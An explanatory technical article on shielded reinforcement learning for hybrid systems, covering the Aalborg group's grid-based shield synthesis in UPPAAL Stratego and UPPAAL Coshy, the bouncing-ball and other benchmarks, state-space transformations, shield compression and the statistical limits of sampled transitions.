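# Shielded reinforcement learning for hybrid systems with UPPAAL Stratego

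## Learned controllers, hybrid systems and UPPAAL Stratego

Shielded reinforcement learning trains automatic controllers for systems in which some states must never occur. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions to choose, guided by a cost or reward after each one. A shield specifies, for each state, the actions after which the system can still be kept safe, and the learner may choose only among these. A group at Aalborg University in Denmark, led by Kim Guldstrand Larsen, builds shields for physical systems such as cruise controls, voltage converters and oil pumps. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's method, and *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates it.

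Reinforcement learning needs a shield because it optimises average performance, and nothing in the training rules out a rare disaster. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds a penalty for unsafe states to the cost during training. But the learner minimises expected cost, so a penalty counts only in proportion to its probability. If an accident costs 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand risk of it adds 1 to the expected cost, and training will favour taking that risk whenever doing so lowers the expected cost elsewhere by more than 1. A larger penalty raises the saving needed to justify the risk but does not rule the risk out. It can also make the controller worse at its job, so the result may be neither safe nor optimal, according to the 2023 paper.

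With a shield, safety no longer has to be encoded in the cost function. The designer states a safety property φ, a set of states that the system must never leave. A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions, s₀a₀s₁a₁…, and it is safe if every state in it belongs to φ. A shield is a function from states to sets of allowed actions such that every run that uses only allowed actions is safe. A shield that allowed only one safe action in each state would meet this definition but leave the learner nothing to optimise, so the aim is the most permissive shield, which allows every action that can safely be allowed.

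In pre-shielding, the shield is active during and after learning, so the learner can take only allowed actions. In post-shielding, the learner trains without restriction, and the shield corrects its choices only after training. According to Brorholt's master's thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022), post-shielding is called for when a third party supplies the trained controller or when safety concerns come up after an expensive training run. The risk is that the controller has learned a plan that leads through forbidden states, so it performs badly when the shield keeps diverting it.

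Other papers use similar words to describe where the shield sits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) distinguishes "preemptive" shielding, which gives the learner a list of safe actions, from "post-posed" shielding, which overwrites an unsafe choice. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), a joint paper from Graz and Aalborg by Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, likewise uses "post-shield" for a component placed after the system, and its shield was also active during training.

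The term "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed attaching a small corrective circuit to a design too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. However the controller is optimised, the two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield monitors the outputs and changes them only when they would break such a rule, and then as little as possible. Brorholt's thesis dates the term to the 2017 paper, but the 2023 paper credits the earlier hardware work.

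### The bouncing ball

The state of a hybrid system evolves continuously, following differential equations, and also changes in sudden jumps. The Aalborg papers use the example of a ball that a player must keep bouncing. *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this benchmark, and the numbers below come from the 2023 version.

The ball's state consists of its height p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, with upward as positive. In the air, p′ = v and v′ = −9.81. When the ball hits the ground, its velocity instantly changes sign and it keeps between 85% and 97% of its speed, with the fraction chosen uniformly at random. The ball starts at rest from a random height between 7 and 10 m.

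Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit the ball. Each hit carries a penalty of 1 and works only if the ball is at 4 m or higher. If the ball is falling at no more than 4 m/s, the hit sets its velocity to 4 m/s downward. If it is rising with velocity v, the hit sends it down with a random velocity between −v − 4 and −0.9v − 4. Hitting a rising ball therefore adds more energy than hitting it at the top of its arc, which adds energy equivalent to about 0.8 m of height. The ball counts as dead when p ≤ 0.01 and |v| ≤ 1, meaning it is almost on the ground and barely moving. The safety property is the set of all other states.

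The ball can become impossible to save long before it stops bouncing. Height after a bounce is proportional to the square of the speed, so a bounce with the worst damping keeps 0.85², or 72%, of the height. At that damping, a ball dropped from 7 m and not hit rises to 5.1 m after the first bounce and 3.7 m after the second, which is too low for the player to reach. With the mildest damping, the same ball stays within reach for nine bounces. A shield must therefore assume the worst bounce, even though it is rare, and forbid "no hit" in states that look harmless.

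Brorholt and colleagues tried reward shaping, giving the learner in UPPAAL Stratego a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball die. The learner found a strategy that needed few hits, about 48 expected in 120 seconds, but the strategy was still unsafe.

### From the hybrid system to a decision process

To compute a shield or train a learner, one needs a mathematical model of the choices. The simpler of the two that the group uses is the Euclidean Markov decision process. It consists of

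- a closed and bounded state space S in k-dimensional space, with an initial state s₀;
- a finite set of actions;
- a function T that gives, for each state s and action a, a probability density T(s, a) over the next state;
- a cost C(s, a, s′) for each step, and a set of goal states at which the run ends.

The next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. If a strategy σ picks action a in state s with probability σ(s)(a), its expected cost E(s) is zero in a goal state and otherwise satisfies

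E(s) = Σₐ σ(s)(a) · ∫ T(s, a)(s′) · (C(s, a, s′) + E(s′)) ds′.

In words, the expected cost from a state is the cost of the next step plus the expected cost from the state it leads to, averaged over all possible outcomes. The learner looks for the strategy that minimizes E(s₀). For the ball, the state also includes the elapsed time, and a run ends after 120 seconds or when the ball is dead.

This model changes state in steps, but the ball moves continuously. The hybrid Markov decision process also describes what happens between two decisions. It keeps the states, actions, costs and goals, but replaces T with a control period P, a function N for the immediate effect of an action, such as the change of velocity in a hit, and a stochastic hybrid system H that describes how the state evolves until the next decision. For the ball, P is 0.1 seconds. H consists of a flow function for the continuous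 motion, a density for the time of the next jump and a density for the state after the jump. While the ball is in the air, its height after t seconds is exactly p + vt − 4.905t² and its velocity is v − 9.81t. The time of the next jump is not random here, since height and velocity determine when the ball lands, but the loss of speed at the bounce is random.

Every hybrid Markov decision process H induces a Euclidean one, obtained by observing the state once per control period P and ignoring the path in between. T(s, a) is the density of the state that H reaches after time P when it starts from N(s, a). Take a ball at 5 m that is rising at 2 m/s. If the player does nothing, 0.1 seconds later the ball is at 5.15 m and rising at 1.02 m/s, with certainty. If the player hits it, its velocity jumps to a value between −6 and −5.8 m/s, and at the next decision it is between 4.35 and 4.37 m high and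 falling at 6.8 to 7.0 m/s. In this case, the density T(s, a) is spread over a narrow strip of states.

The induced process omits the path between decisions, so it can only establish safety at the moments of decision. A system could leave φ and return within one period without the run showing it. This hardly matters for the ball, because a ball that leaves the ground at 1 m/s rises about 5 cm and can never be hit again, so the failure will show up at a later decision. It would matter for a voltage that must stay within limits at every instant. In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) worked with an earlier form of the hybrid model and required safety throughout the period, which they established using a numerical method with guaranteed error bounds. The 2025 version of the ball model instead records the failure as an event. A ball that lands too slowly goes to a location named Stop,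 and the safety property is that this never happens.

### The parts of UPPAAL Stratego

UPPAAL is a verification tool that researchers in Uppsala and Aalborg have developed since 1995. Its models are timed automata, which are diagrams of locations and transitions with clocks that measure how long the system has been in a location. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) combined UPPAAL with two of its offshoots and a learning method. The first offshoot, UPPAAL Tiga, solves timed games, in which a controller and an opponent move on a timed automaton, and returns a strategy that wins against everything the opponent can do. The second, UPPAAL SMC, does statistical model checking by running the model many times to estimate the probability of an event or an expected cost, with a confidence interval. The learning method comes from *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen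 and colleagues, 2014) and uses simulation to search for a strategy with low expected cost. The combination added a query language in which strategies have names, so a user can compute a strategy, learn a better one that uses only the choices the first allows, and then test the result.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the learning method in 2019, after finding that on some problems, the bouncing ball among them, the old one showed no sign of settling on a good strategy. A continuous state space has too many states for a table of costs, so their version of Q-learning keeps one estimate Qₐ(ν) for each action a and each region ν of the space, and starts with a single region that covers everything. When a simulated step with cost c leads from region ν to region ν′, the estimate becomes

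Qₐ(ν) ← (1 − 1/n) · Qₐ(ν) + (1/n) · (c + min Q(ν′)),

where n counts the visits to ν up to a fixed cap and the minimum runs over the actions available next. Meanwhile the algorithm considers one possible cut of each region per dimension, and keeps a running mean and variance of the cost on either side. If the two sides go on looking different, it splits the region there. The partition thus becomes fine where the cost varies and stays coarse elsewhere. A sister algorithm, M-learning, uses the same idea but estimates how often each region leads to each other region, and calculates the costs from that.

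With one ball and 10,000 training runs, the median cost was 39 for M-learning and 40 for Q-learning, compared with 160 for the best of the older algorithms. Jaeger and colleagues set safety aside, and it cannot be inferred from these costs. Their partition also differs from the fixed grid on which the group later computed shields.

### Safety through timed games

Stratego had its own method for safe learning from the start, though it wasn't called shielding. The method first removes the costs and probabilities from the model, which leaves a timed game. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with a rain tank and a valve. In the full model, dry spells last between 6 and 12 time units, and every length in that range is equally likely. The timed game keeps the range but not the probabilities,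 so an opponent can choose the worst length for the controller every time.

This step loses nothing relevant to safety, because the opponent can do only what already had some chance of happening, and a safe strategy must withstand all of that, however improbable. UPPAAL Tiga then solves the game and returns the most permissive safe strategy. The learner takes the probabilities and costs back into account and looks for the lowest-cost behaviour among the actions that this strategy allows. The result is safe because the strategy permits every action in it. Probabilities therefore matter only for the cost, where planning for the worst case at every turn would be wasteful. Brorholt's thesis describes this arrangement as a form of pre-shielding.

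The guarantee is absolute for the model, but it depends on Tiga being able to solve the game, which requires the model's continuous variables to be clocks. All clocks in a timed automaton advance at the same steady rate, so Tiga can handle infinitely many states at once as zones, which are sets defined by bounds on clock values and on the differences between them. The height of a ball does not change at a steady rate. UPPAAL's modelling language can describe it with differential equations, but these make the synthesis problem that Tiga solves undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. It is also undecidable which states a general hybrid system can reach.

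One way around this is to discretize the continuous variables by hand. Ashok and colleagues did so for a cruise control that must keep a safe distance from the car in front, and used error bounds to extend the guarantee from the discrete game to the continuous motion. This worked, but it needed careful design for that particular model, and the error-bounding method was made for continuous motion, not for systems that also jump.

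Stratego's other parts, learning and statistical model checking, can handle differential equations because they only need a model they can simulate, so only the safe strategy was missing. In his June 2022 thesis, supervised by Larsen, Florian Lorber and Peter Gjøl Jensen, Brorholt computed that strategy outside UPPAAL, on a grid of small squares over the state space, and loaded it into Stratego as an external function in place of Tiga's strategy. The 2023 paper, by the same four and Christian Schilling, extended the technique to hybrid Markov decision processes in general.

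## Computing a shield on a grid of states

A shield must specify the allowed actions for every state, but a hybrid system has infinitely many states. The Aalborg method therefore divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells, and computes one set of allowed actions for each. A granularity γ splits every dimension into intervals [kγ, kγ + γ), where k is an integer, and a cell combines one interval from each dimension. Because the intervals are half-open, each state s lies in exactly one cell, written [s]. In 2023 Brorholt and colleagues used the same γ in every dimension. UPPAAL Coshy lets each dimension have its own, since a height and a velocity may need different resolutions.

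The transition relation records how the system can move between cells. Cell C leads to cell C′ under action a, written C →ᵃ C′, if some state in C can reach some state in C′ in one control period:

C →ᵃ C′ exactly when T(s, a)(s′) > 0 for some s in C and some s′ in C′.

The size of the density does not matter as long as it is positive. A cell often leads to several others even when the system is deterministic, because states in the same cell can end up in different cells.

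The cells and the transition relation define a two-player safety game. The controller picks an action a in the current cell C, and an opponent then picks any cell that C leads to under a. The opponent wins by reaching a cell that is not entirely inside the safety property φ, and the controller wins if the game goes on forever. As in UPPAAL Tiga's timed games, a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. This makes an absolute guarantee possible, but it can be too cautious, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

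### Solving the game

Let S₀ be the set of cells that lie entirely inside φ. The safe cells are the largest set S for which

S = S₀ ∩ { C : there is an action a such that every C′ with C →ᵃ C′ is in S }.

The set S appears on both sides of the equation because a cell is safe only if some action keeps the system in safe cells. To find S, the algorithm starts with S₀ and removes every cell where no action is guaranteed to keep the system in the current set. Those removals may leave other cells without a safe action, so it repeats the step until nothing changes. The set can only shrink and the number of cells is finite, so the process ends. The result is a fixed point of the equation. The word "largest" is needed because the empty set also satisfies the equation.

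The most permissive shield then follows directly:

ν(C) = { a : every C′ with C →ᵃ C′ is in S }.

This part of the computation takes little time once the transition relation is known. According to Könighofer and colleagues, an algorithm that works backwards from the unsafe states takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

In an invented example, a controller must keep the level of a tank in [0, 4) by turning a pump on or off each period. "Off" lowers the level by 1. "On" raises it by 0.5, except that below level 1 the pump loses suction and the level drops by 0.5. Cells of width 1 give the following transitions and shield.

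| Cell | "Off" leads to | "On" leads to | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | outside | outside or [0, 1) | none |
| [1, 2) | [0, 1) | [1, 2) or [2, 3) | on |
| [2, 3) | [1, 2) | [2, 3) or [3, 4) | on, off |
| [3, 4) | [2, 3) | [3, 4) or outside | off |

All four cells start in S₀. The first round removes [0, 1), because either action could take the level out of range. The second round removes nothing, because each remaining cell still has an action that leads only to remaining cells. But "off" is now forbidden in [1, 2), because it leads to [0, 1).

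### What carries over to the real system

A shield ν for the grid gives a shield σ for the real-valued system: σ(s) = ν([s]), where [s] is the cell containing s. Suppose the system is in a state s in a safe cell C and takes an allowed action a. The next state s′ lies in some cell C′. Since a can take the system from s to s′, C leads to C′ under a, so C′ is one of the cells the opponent could have picked. An allowed action leads only to safe cells, so C′ is safe, and the same argument applies to the next step. A shielded run that starts in a safe cell is therefore in φ at every decision.

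The proof requires the relation to contain every transition that can happen. Extra transitions make the shield stricter, but a missing one can make it unsafe. The Aalborg tools estimate the relation by simulation, so they may miss some transitions.

A system may have a safe strategy even when the grid has none. If the tank's cells have width 2, there are only two cells, [0, 2) and [2, 4). In the lower cell, both actions could empty the tank, so the first round removes it. In the upper cell, "on" could cause an overflow and "off" could lead to the lower cell, so the second round removes that too. Yet a tank at level 2.5 is easy to keep safe. One period of "off" takes it to 1.5, and two periods of "on" bring it back to 2.5.

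The error arises because the game tracks only the cell, not the exact state. After "off" at level 2.5, the tank is at 1.5, which lies in [0, 2). The opponent may then continue as if the level were 0.2, from which the tank cannot recover. No real run contains that jump from 1.5 to 0.2, but the shield has to guard against it.

A shield computed on a grid is the most permissive only for that grid. In the tank example with cells of width 1, the shield forbids "on" throughout [3, 4), although a tank at 3.2 would only rise to 3.7. With cells of width 0.5, the shield allows exactly the safe actions everywhere.

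Brorholt's thesis gives a less artificial example, a benchmark called the random walk, in which a player must cover a distance of 1 before time 1 by choosing between fast and slow steps. A fast step covers 0.17 in 0.05 units of time, with an error of up to 0.04 in both. The worst fast step therefore covers 0.13 in 0.09, so a player who always moves fast arrives after eight steps at time 0.72 even in the worst case. However, with cells of side 0.1 or 0.05, the shield allowed no action at the start. With cells of side 0.05, rounding to whole cells turns the worst fast step into a distance of 0.10 in a time of 0.10, which is just too slow. With cells of side 0.02, the start became safe, and with cells of side 0.005, the shield allowed both actions in a larger area.

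Cutting every cell in half along each dimension never makes the shield stricter if the relation is exact, because each smaller cell can reach only places that the original cell could reach. The thesis did not prove that the shield approaches the true one as the cells shrink. It is also hard to measure how many safe states the grid loses, because the true set of safe states is usually unknown. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) describes a way to bound this loss for systems in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one. A cautious finite model provides a controller that works on the real system, and a second model that errs in the other direction is used only to measure the gap. In a vehicle example with 280 × 60 discrete states, the cautious controller covered almost the maximum possible number of states.

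### Between decisions and beyond the edges

The grid game, like the decision process behind it, covers only the moments when the player chooses an action. Brorholt noted that the bouncing ball can pass through a cell with no safe actions if it leaves before the player next acts. On a plot of height against velocity, the border of the unsafe area looks like a staircase, with steps as long as the distance the ball travels in 0.1 seconds.

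A failure between decisions counts if the state records it, as the location Stop does in the 2025 ball model. The location is a discrete variable and is part of the cell, so every cell with the value Stop is outside φ from the start. Including the location doubles the number of cells, but ensures that the failure is always represented in the game.

The grid must also be finite, but the ball has no natural maximum height or speed. Brorholt and colleagues send every transition that leaves the grid to one extra cell, which leads only to itself. By default, UPPAAL Coshy reports an error if a transition leaves the grid. The user can instead declare the extra cell safe or unsafe, or let the tool decide by testing some states beyond the edge. If the cell is declared unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast, even though such a ball is in no danger of stopping.

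### The number of cells

A grid with m intervals in each of k dimensions has mᵏ cells. At 100 intervals per dimension, that makes 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for six. Halving γ multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ. For the ball in the 2023 paper, halving γ from 0.02 to 0.01 raised the number from 900,000 to 3.6 million. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) describes a consensus that methods based on finite models of this kind scale poorly, especially in high dimensions.

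The simplest way to shrink the grid is to leave variables out. The ball model also has a hit counter and a clock that measures the time to the next decision. Neither needs a dimension, because the counter affects cost but not safety and the clock is always zero when the player acts. Leaving out a variable that does affect safety can make the shield unsound, and the tool relies on the user to choose correctly. The user lists the variables in the query, with a range and a number of intervals for each continuous one. An example in the UPPAAL documentation page *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* divides a water level from −1 to 11 into 24 intervals and combines them with the tank model's 5 locations, which makes 120 cells.

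### Changing the coordinates

A grid can also need many cells because its lines cut across the system's motion. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a point that circles a round obstacle at the origin. The point stays at a constant distance from the origin, so it never hits the obstacle unless it starts inside it. But with square cells of side 1 and a period of 1.2, every cell contains some state that leads to a removed cell, so the fixed point is empty. In polar coordinates, which describe the point by its angle and its distance from the origin, the motion changes only the angle. The obstacle then fills whole rows of the grid, and no other cell is removed.

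The method needs a function f that translates the original coordinates into new ones, and its inverse f⁻¹. It lays the grid over the new coordinates. To find out where a state t leads, it translates t back, applies the original dynamics for one period and translates the result forward:

next(t, a) = f(δ(f⁻¹(t), a)),

where δ gives the possible next states in the original system. The same fixed-point computation then yields a shield ν, and in operation the allowed actions in state s are ν([f(s)]). The 2024 paper proves that this shield is safe for the original system if the relation between the new cells is exact. The learner can go on using the original coordinates.

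For the ball, a suitable coordinate is its mechanical energy per kilogram, E = gp + v²/2, with g = 9.81. In free fall, p′ = v and v′ = −g, and therefore

E′ = gp′ + vv′ = gv − gv = 0.

The energy is constant while the ball rises and falls, and it changes only at a bounce or a hit.

A fall from 7 m lasts about twelve decisions. On a grid over height and velocity, the opponent can shift the ball to the worst point of its cell at each decision, and these small losses add up, so the cells must be tiny. Even wide cells work on a grid over energy and velocity, because the ball stays in the same energy interval for the whole flight.

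Energy alone is not enough, because a hit works only at 4 m or higher and a ball with a given energy can be above or below that height. Adding velocity determines the height, p = (E − v²/2)/g. Adding height instead determines the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, and every cell came out unsafe.

The 2024 paper tested the approach on three systems, including a satellite and a cart-pole. The satellite model adds two actions to the circling point, which move it inward or outward by 1% of its distance from the centre. The satellite must avoid several round obstacles and stay within distance 2 of the centre. The cart-pole is a pole hinged on a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to keep the pole within 0.2095 radians (12°) of upright.

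| System | Original coordinates | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | height, velocity | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | no matching run | 1.3 s |
| Satellite | x, y | angle, distance from centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Cart-pole | angle, angular velocity | angle, corrected angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

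For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues compare the 1.3 seconds with 19 minutes and report a reduction of three orders of magnitude. But the 19 minutes come from the 2023 experiment, whose grid had 3.6 million cells rather than 520,000. In the same experiment, a grid of 900,000 cells took 2 minutes and 14 seconds, which suggests a speed-up closer to a hundredfold. Comparing cell counts is also inexact, because the group chose the grid sizes by eye to make the plotted shields look alike. In all three cases, each shield allows something that the other forbids.

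For the satellite, polar coordinates improved precision as well as speed. The original shield ruled out a wide ring around the central obstacle where flying straight ahead is safe, and this ring disappeared. The other obstacles still needed a fairly fine grid, because each has a tail of states behind it in which the satellite can no longer safely fly straight ahead.

No conserved quantity was available for the cart-pole, so the group derived its coordinates from a failed attempt. On a grid of 20 × 20 cells over angle θ and angular velocity ω, the fixed point was empty. After only three rounds, however, the remaining cells formed a curved band. A shield from that stage would guarantee safety for only three steps, but the band showed roughly where the real boundaries run. The group fitted a cubic polynomial to the middle of the band,

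q(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ,

and replaced ω with ω − q(θ), which straightens the band. A grid of 400 cells then produced a usable shield. The saving is small, since the original 900-cell grid took only half a second. The case matters more as a sign that useful coordinates can come from a computation and not only from knowledge of the physics, although the group had not yet turned the steps into a general procedure.

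### Storing the shield

A finished shield stores one action set per cell, and a table with a million entries may not fit on the small processor that runs a pump or a converter. But most neighbouring cells have the same action set. In the tank, the eight cells of width 0.5 form only four intervals with different action sets: no action below 1, only "on" from 1 to 2, both actions from 2 to 3.5, and only "off" above 3.5.

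In 2025 Brorholt and colleagues introduced an algorithm called CAAP, short for "Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings", which merges such cells into larger boxes, or regions. It starts with every cell as its own region. It takes one that it has not yet processed, picks a dimension at random and moves the region's upper edge one step outward. The larger region must satisfy three rules:

1. All cells in it have the same action set.
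2. It does not overlap a region that the algorithm has already completed.
3. It does not cut an original region so that the remainder is no longer a single box.

If the step breaks one of the first two rules, the algorithm undoes it and stops expanding in that dimension. If it breaks the third, the algorithm first tries to expand further in the same direction to take in the rest of the damaged region. When no dimension is left to expand in, the region is complete and the algorithm starts the next one. The third rule prevents a merger from creating more regions than it removes. It has no effect on a plain grid, where each original region is a single cell, but it matters when the algorithm runs again on its own output.

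To look up a state quickly, the controller needs a decision tree, which tests conditions such as "velocity is below 3" until it reaches an action set. A second algorithm builds the tree from the regions. At each node, it looks for a condition that splits few regions and leaves about half of them on each side. Some regions have to be split, so the tree has slightly more pieces than the list of regions. The tree then goes back into CAAP, and the process repeats until the size stops falling. Most of the reduction comes in the first pass. CAAP is greedy and partly random, so it doesn't necessarily find the smallest set of regions, but the compact shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

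| System | Cells | Regions after CAAP | Time for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s |

The boost converter is a circuit that raises a DC voltage. The ball's reduction is by a factor of about 480, partly because half of its cells have the location Stop and allow no actions.

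CAAP saves storage but not computation, because the full grid must be built before merging can begin. Computing the converter's shield took almost 24 minutes, and reducing it took 21 seconds. A change of coordinates makes the grid itself smaller and can be combined with CAAP. For the ball, dividing energy into 25 intervals and velocity into 26 gave 1,300 cells across the two locations. UPPAAL Coshy computed the shield in 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced it to 79 regions.

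## Sampled transitions and how far the shield can be trusted

The safety proof for the grid requires a complete transition relation, so one must decide for every action and every pair of cells C and C′ whether C leads to C′. For the ball and the action "no hit", assuming at most one bounce per period, the answer is yes if C contains a state from which

- the ball flies freely for 0.1 seconds and ends in C′, or
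- the ball lands at some time t ≤ 0.1, keeps a fraction β of its speed between 0.85 and 0.97, flies on for the remaining 0.1 − t seconds and ends in C′.

Height and velocity are polynomials in time here, and an algorithm can decide every such statement about polynomials and real numbers. However, Brorholt and colleagues noted in 2023 that it may need doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the motion involves trigonometric functions, the question becomes undecidable. The group therefore replaced the exact answer with simulations, an approach it calls the "barbaric method", a term it credits to the hybrid systems researcher Oded Maler.

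### The sampling algorithm

For a cell C and an action a, the 2023 algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set R.
2. Place n evenly spaced supporting points along each dimension of C. In k dimensions this makes nᵏ states.
3. Apply a to each of these states. A hit, for example, changes the ball's velocity at once.
4. Simulate the hybrid system from there for one control period.
5. Add the cell in which the simulation ends to R.

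The relation then has a transition from C under a to each cell in R and to no other cell. For the ball at γ = 0.01 and n = 4, the grid has 3.6 million cells. With two actions and 16 points per cell, this requires 115 million simulations of 0.1 seconds each.

One simulation shows only one outcome of a random event. The 2023 method can address this in two ways. The first is to treat the random quantity as an extra dimension and sample it evenly too. With four damping values, the ball would need 64 simulations per cell instead of 16. This covers the whole range of outcomes, even if the extremes are improbable. The second is to use only the worst value, which for the ball is the bounce that loses the most speed. This needs no extra simulations, but it works only if one outcome is clearly the worst, which is not the case for a voltage that can be both too high and too low.

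For both remedies, the group had to write each model's sampling code by hand. UPPAAL Coshy has to work on any UPPAAL model, and Brorholt and colleagues found it difficult to detect automatically where a model uses randomness. The tool therefore lets the simulator draw random outcomes as usual and repeats each simulation m times. This also allows unbounded distributions, which an even grid of values could not cover. The group used m = 1 for the ball and m = 20 for the boost converter and the random walk, whose outcomes vary more.

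Sampling can miss rare outcomes. In the random walk, n = 4 and m = 20 give 320 simulations per cell and action. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 73% chance that none of the 320 simulations produces it. For the ball, n = 3 and m = 1 give only nine simulations. With the damping of the 2023 model, a ball that lands at 10 m/s leaves the ground at 8.5 to 9.7 m/s. This range spans about 60 of the tool's velocity intervals, so nine simulations cannot find them all. The group expects that the tool could handle many sources of randomness systematically in future.

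UPPAAL Coshy also does not require a fixed control period. It runs each simulation until the controller next has a choice. In one example, the player of the ball game must wait a random time between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds before each decision, and the resulting shield differs slightly from the one for decisions at regular intervals.

### What sampling can miss

If the simulator is numerically accurate, every transition in the sampled relation is real, because a simulation produced it. The only possible errors are therefore missing transitions, which may cause the shield to allow actions it should block.

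For example, with n = 1 in the tank from the previous section, UPPAAL Coshy's formula puts the only supporting point at the lower corner of each cell. In the top cell, [3, 4), "on" raises the level from 3 to 3.5, which is still in the cell, so the shield allows "on" throughout the cell. But from 3.7, "on" raises the level to 4.2 and the tank overflows. With n = 2, the second point lies just below 4, and simulating "on" from there leads to an overflow.

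The single sample misses three other transitions, all under "on". One leads from [0, 1) to itself. Below level 1 the pump loses suction and the level drops by 0.5, so a tank at 0.7 ends at 0.2, while the sample at 0 ends outside the grid. The others lead from [1, 2) to [2, 3) and from [2, 3) to [3, 4). None of the three changes the shield, because the first starts in a cell that is unsafe anyway and the other two lead to safe cells. Missed transitions matter only if the samples miss every unsafe cell that an action can lead to, since a single sample that lands in one is enough to forbid the action. Brorholt and colleagues give this robustness as one reason their shields work in practice.

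UPPAAL Coshy also uses this sampling to decide which cells satisfy the safety property. It accepts a cell if all the sampled states satisfy the property, so it can wrongly accept a cell where the property's boundary passes between samples. This cannot happen when the property only forbids a location such as Stop, because all states in a cell share a location.

A missed transition can also take the system to a cell where the shield allows no action. For states outside the safe set, Könighofer and colleagues advise defining a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

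### Accuracy and test runs

To measure how many transitions the sampling misses, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball, simulated one step from each under a random action, and counted how often the relation contained the resulting transition. With n = 3, the relation contained more than 99% of these transitions for every granularity of 1 or less. Adding supporting points improved coverage more than shrinking the cells did.

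This figure is an average over the whole state space, but safety depends on the transitions near the edge of the safe set. A 120-second run contains 1,200 decisions, so even 99% accuracy could leave about a dozen transitions per run unrecorded. The more direct test was to let an agent choose at random among the allowed actions for a million runs and look for failures.

| System | γ | n | Time to compute | Result |
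|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 16 | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run |
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 2 | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 16 | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
| Boost converter | 0.05 | 2 | 41 s | no unsafe run |
| Boost converter | 0.05 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | initial state judged unsafe |
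| Boost converter | 0.05 | 4 | 3 min 30 s | initial state judged unsafe |
| Boost converter | 0.02 | 2 | 3 min 43 s | no unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 2 | 32 min 15 s | no unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 4 | 5 h 23 min | no unsafe run |

For the ball at γ = 0.02, increasing the supporting points from n = 2 to n = 4 added only 24 seconds to the computation and removed the failures. The oil pump has more dimensions, so the same change made its computation take ten times as long.

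For the boost converter at γ = 0.05, sampling two points per dimension (n = 2) yielded a shield, but with three or four, the algorithm found no safe strategy from the initial state. The extra points revealed real transitions. The exact relation contains these and possibly more, so the initial state must also be unsafe in the exact game on this grid, and the shield for n = 2 exists only because sampling missed some transitions. The safety proof does not cover this shield, yet it had no failures in a million runs. Two errors probably offset each other, since coarse cells make the game too pessimistic and missing transitions make it too optimistic. They may not offset each other in another system. A shield that disappears as n grows is a reason to use smaller cells, and at γ = 0.02 the converter had a shield for every n tested.

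### What a clean test proves

If a run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. A two-sided 99% confidence interval puts half a percent on each side, so its upper limit is the p for which

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.005, which gives p ≈ 5.3/N.

A million clean runs therefore show, at this level of confidence, that a run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9995%. Brorholt and colleagues give this figure for the cruise control, the boost converter and the oil pump. For the ball they give 99.9999%, which would take about 5.3 million clean runs, but they again report only a million. The ball's figure should presumably also be 99.9995%.

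The 2025 paper has a similar slip. Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield with 10,000 runs, which gives a failure probability of at most 0.00053, and they report this limit for the ball. But their summary of all four benchmarks says the shields are at least 99.47% safe, when the correct figure is about 99.947%. The misprint implies a limit on the failure probability that is ten times too high.

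Even within these limits, a controller that runs continuously could fail repeatedly. Playing 120-second runs of the ball game back to back gives 720 runs a day. At that rate, 10,000 clean test runs cannot exclude a failure about every two and a half days, and a million cannot exclude one every nine months.

The limits also apply only to the agent used in the test, because a test covers only the sequences of actions that agent happens to choose, whereas the safety game checks whether any allowed sequence can fail. Brorholt and colleagues used a random agent because a learned one may already act safely most of the time and so test the shield very little.

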